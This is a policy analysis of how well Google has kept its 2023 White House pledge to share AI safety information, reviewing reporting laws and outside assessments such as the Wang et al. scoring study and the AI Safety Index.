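Google first released Argon only to a limited group because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A staged release blurs the line between testing before and after release. An institute that receives a model when the first customers do is too late to protect them, but it can still find problems before the wider public gets access.

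Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for hacking, and for harmful manipulation. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did not mention any outside testing. But independent testers are not necessarily government bodies, since private firms have also tested Gemini models. The sections are therefore better evidence that Google kept its White House commitment on testing than that it kept the one on information sharing.

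### Legal duties and new proposals

Some reporting to governments is now mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Google is almost certainly in that group, given its size and the scale of its models.

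The summaries matter more for the pledge than the incident reports do, because an internal assessment can reveal a danger before it causes harm, while companies normally report incidents afterward. However, the summaries go to a state agency, and California generally doesn't make them public.

The European Union's AI Act places similar duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Since August 2025 they have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and the European Commission gained power to enforce this a year later. Google also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and commits signatories to give the AI Office a safety report on each covered model. European officials may therefore now have a stronger claim to Google's internal findings than the US government,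 which obtained the 2023 pledge.

The reports Google is legally required to file are little evidence of whether it keeps voluntary promises. Its absence from the Paris Call, a November 2026 declaration whose signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, is more relevant. Google broke no earlier promise by staying out, but its absence is at least a little awkward because it had agreed in 2023 to work toward something similar.

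In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models independently, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026). If such a body shared its results with officials, it could give them evidence that didn't depend on each company's own account. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards organisation that would operate without government oversight, so it would need a separate arrangement to share its results with officials.

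## How have outside assessors judged Google's record?

Outside assessors generally rank Google among the better AI companies on sharing safety information, behind Anthropic and either behind or level with OpenAI. But none has reported seeing what Google tells rivals or governments in private. They relied mainly on public information about the bodies Google belongs to, the agreements it has signed and the documents it has published. The most detailed assessment gave Google three points out of four on the information-sharing commitment, two of them solely for its membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

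### Reviews after one year

In July 2024, MIT Technology Review published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkilä, 2024). The magazine asked the seven original signers what they had done under each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Outside experts commented on the results. The magazine's verdict on information sharing was "More work is needed".

That verdict covered all the signers, not Google specifically. The evidence was also thin, because it consisted of brief answers that companies gave to journalists, as Wang and colleagues point out. The magazine found more progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing. This is roughly to be expected, since a company can watermark its own images alone but needs its rivals' cooperation to exchange warnings.

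The experts included Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation*. Another expert, Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how companies handled their own products, but said they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on good governance and the protection of rights.

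Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, was more critical at about the same time. He said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, satisfied the wording of the commitment on third-party reporting but excluded jailbreaks and cases where someone gets a model to help with misuse.

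None of Stein-Perlman's examples in the article concerns a failure to share information. The bug bounty case is still relevant because companies promised to share information on jailbreaks, among other subjects. A company that doesn't pay outsiders to report jailbreaks will probably hear about fewer of them, and so have fewer to share.

### The study of sixteen companies

Of these assessments, only the study by Wang and colleagues gives Google its own score on the information-sharing commitment. They checked all 16 signers against 30 yes-or-no indicators, relying on what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and excluding leaks and press reports. They collected each company's main documents by hand, then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, about each company on each indicator, and read the pages it returned.

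Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest until it settled on a score. The initial agreement was clearly better than chance. Companies earned slightly more than half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers blamed their disagreements partly on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

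Google earned 23 of the 30 points, or 76.7%. It came third, after OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80%), and well above the average of about 53%. This total counts each indicator equally, so the commitment on public reporting, with seven indicators, has more weight than the one on information sharing, with four. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, Google's score falls to 72% and Microsoft overtakes it.

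The overall score therefore reveals little about information sharing, which supplied only three of Google's 23 points. On that commitment Google tied with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned all four points. The latest version of the study gives these reasons for Google's scores:

| Indicator | Google's score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing with companies | 1 | Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which helps companies share information |
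| Sharing with government | 0 | Google mentioned conferences and other meetings but described no sustained mechanism, and did not make clear whether it shared anything non-public |
| Having a forum | 1 | Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| The forum sharing information on risks | 1 | The Frontier Model Forum shares such information |

Of the four points, the one for having a forum is the hardest to dispute. It is also the least informative, because all 16 companies earned it through the Consortium, including Apple, which scored only 13.3% overall.

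Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with MIT Technology Review's. The two assessments are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Rishi Bommasani, one of the study's four authors, had advised the magazine on its review, and Wang and colleagues thank the magazine's reporter, Melissa Heikkilä, for discussions.

### How much depends on Forum membership

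The study gave Google points for sharing with companies and for the Frontier Model Forum sharing information on risks, in both cases because Google belongs to the forum. It cites no example of Google warning another company about anything.

The study's point for sharing information with companies looks too generous. The scoring rules require that information to go beyond what is public. But the study's evidence ends about three months before the Forum announced its members' sharing agreement, and the earlier briefings the Forum has described covered material that companies had already published.

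The scorers were stricter in some other cases. They gave Adobe no point for its work with other companies on labelling digital content, because they saw no sign that it involved non-public information. They also did not assume that members of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium told each other about risks. But IBM earned the point for sharing with companies simply by belonging to the AI Alliance, an industry group.

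The point for sharing information on risks through a forum is easier to defend. The White House wrote only that a forum "can" facilitate such sharing, and the scoring notes require a forum that restricts who may join and how members use the information, which is mostly a test of its design. The Frontier Model Forum was at least a closed body with a safety purpose, although its detailed rules on using shared information came later.

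If both points required evidence of an actual exchange, however, Google would lose them on the evidence the study cites and keep only the point for having a forum. The table shows how this would change its score on the commitment, and how the score would change if a scorer also credited the agreement Google signed in May 2026 to give the US institute access to its models.

| What counts as sharing between companies | Evidence to the end of 2024 | With the 2026 US agreement |
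| --- | --- | --- |
| Belonging to the Forum | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only a demonstrated exchange | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Google's overall score would range from 21 to 24 points out of 30 (70% to 80%). Its score on information sharing varies much more, from a quarter of the points to all of them, even with no dispute about what Google did.

The stricter test would also lower the scores of other Forum members, with Anthropic dropping from four points to two and Amazon from three to one, because they earned those points for the same reason Google did. Google's low score is therefore not evidence that it shares less than its peers.

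A lenient scorer could restore some of Google's points because Google DeepMind researchers and their university colleagues privately warned OpenAI about ChatGPT in 2023. But one warning from a group of researchers is weak evidence that Google as a whole kept a continuing commitment.

A scorer who trusts the Frontier Model Forum's 2026 statements that its members had exchanged information could also restore the point for the Forum sharing information on risks. The point for Google's own sharing is harder to restore, because those statements don't show that Google sent anything. In its May 2026 brief on information sharing, the Forum described its field as "still in the early stages" of building mechanisms for it, which is a reason to be cautious about giving full credit for membership two years earlier.

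One of the study's main findings is that the six Forum members averaged 74.4% overall, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Two of the points depend on Forum membership, but removing them lowers the members' average only to 67.8%, so most of the gap remains. Forum members seem to have a better public record on the commitments generally, but the comparison can't establish that membership is the cause.

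### Should British testing have earned a point?

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government, through their 2024 agreements giving the US institute access to their models. The scorers did not ask for proof that either company had shared the results of its own safety tests.

By that standard, Google has a good claim to have kept the pledge. The White House text refers to "governments", not only the American one, and testing by British officials is no less informative. Google DeepMind (2025) dates its partnership with the UK institute to November 2023, more than a year before the study's cut-off.

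The study was limited by the public evidence available at the time. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were public before its cut-off, but Google published its account of its British partnership since 2023 almost a year afterward.

The zero was therefore defensible under the study's rules, but it probably understated what Google was doing. If British testing counts, Google's score at the end of 2024 rises to four out of four if Forum membership counts as sharing, or two out of four if it doesn't. The US agreement would then not raise the score further, because Google would already have the government point.

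Under a stricter test that required companies to tell officials what their own staff had found, OpenAI and Anthropic might also lose the points they earned.

### Private sharing and public proof

Under the study's rules, information must be non-public to count as sharing with companies or governments, but the evidence that a company shared it must be public. Usually, only a public sign of a private channel, such as a membership or a signed agreement, meets both conditions. As a result, the scheme mostly measures whether companies have the means to share information, although it was meant to measure whether they share it.

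Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies never promised to publish what they share. A zero therefore means only that the search found no adequate public evidence, and a company that scored zero may still have kept its word. A point earned through membership also does not prove that the company shared anything.

Publishing more about its models would not have raised Google's score for information sharing. Meta had claimed to fulfil that commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but the scorers credited the material only under public reporting. Google's public reports on how hackers use AI would likewise get no credit under information sharing, even though they give other companies and governments useful warnings. The "breach of trust" complaint by UK parliamentarians, which Nolan reported, was mainly about what Google had failed to publish, so it is weak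 evidence about what Google shared in private.

Yes-or-no scoring also ignores quality. Wang and colleagues gave Google a point for including AI systems in its bug bounty program, which Stein-Perlman criticised for excluding jailbreaks. Both judgments are reasonable, since Wang and colleagues checked whether the program covers AI at all, while Stein-Perlman considered whether it covers the flaws that matter most.

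The study proposes regular reporting in a standard format. For example, a company might publish a report six months after signing a commitment, setting out what it did and whether it would have done so anyway. Knowing whether it would have acted anyway would be especially useful for judging Google, whose researchers might have warned OpenAI about the ChatGPT flaw even without the pledge. Google's 2023 progress report didn't address that question.

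### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing and a C overall. For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI a B-, and the other six companies a D+ or lower.

Google's grade for information sharing has improved. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave Google a C, Anthropic an A- and OpenAI a B. Both rivals' grades have since fallen, leaving OpenAI level with Google. Google's overall score fell slightly over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0.

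But the Institute uses "information sharing" to mean something much broader than the White House commitment. Its ten indicators fall into four groups:

- Technical specifications: whether companies disclose the standing instructions they give their models and the rules for how models should behave.
- Voluntary commitments: reporting under the G7's code of conduct, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, answering the Institute's own survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.
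- Risks and incidents: reporting serious incidents and notifying governments, and openness about extreme risks.
- Public policy: how companies engage with proposed AI safety regulations.

The indicator on serious incidents and government notifications is the closest to the pledge. Most of the others concern public disclosure or a company's policy positions, so Google could improve its grade by publishing more about how its models work, without telling rivals or officials about any new dangers.

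Readers also can't tell from the grade how Google did on incident reporting. A panel of seven experts reviewed the evidence and graded each company on the area as a whole. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute published only the average. The evidence ran to 3 June 2026, about a month after Google signed its agreement with the US institute, so reviewers could have considered the agreement, but the B- doesn't show whether they did.

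The Index also doubts the reliability of promises like the one Google made in 2023. It found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that this made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The warning is fair, but it is in tension with the Index's own grading, since several of its information-sharing indicators concern whether companies have signed or endorsed such statements.
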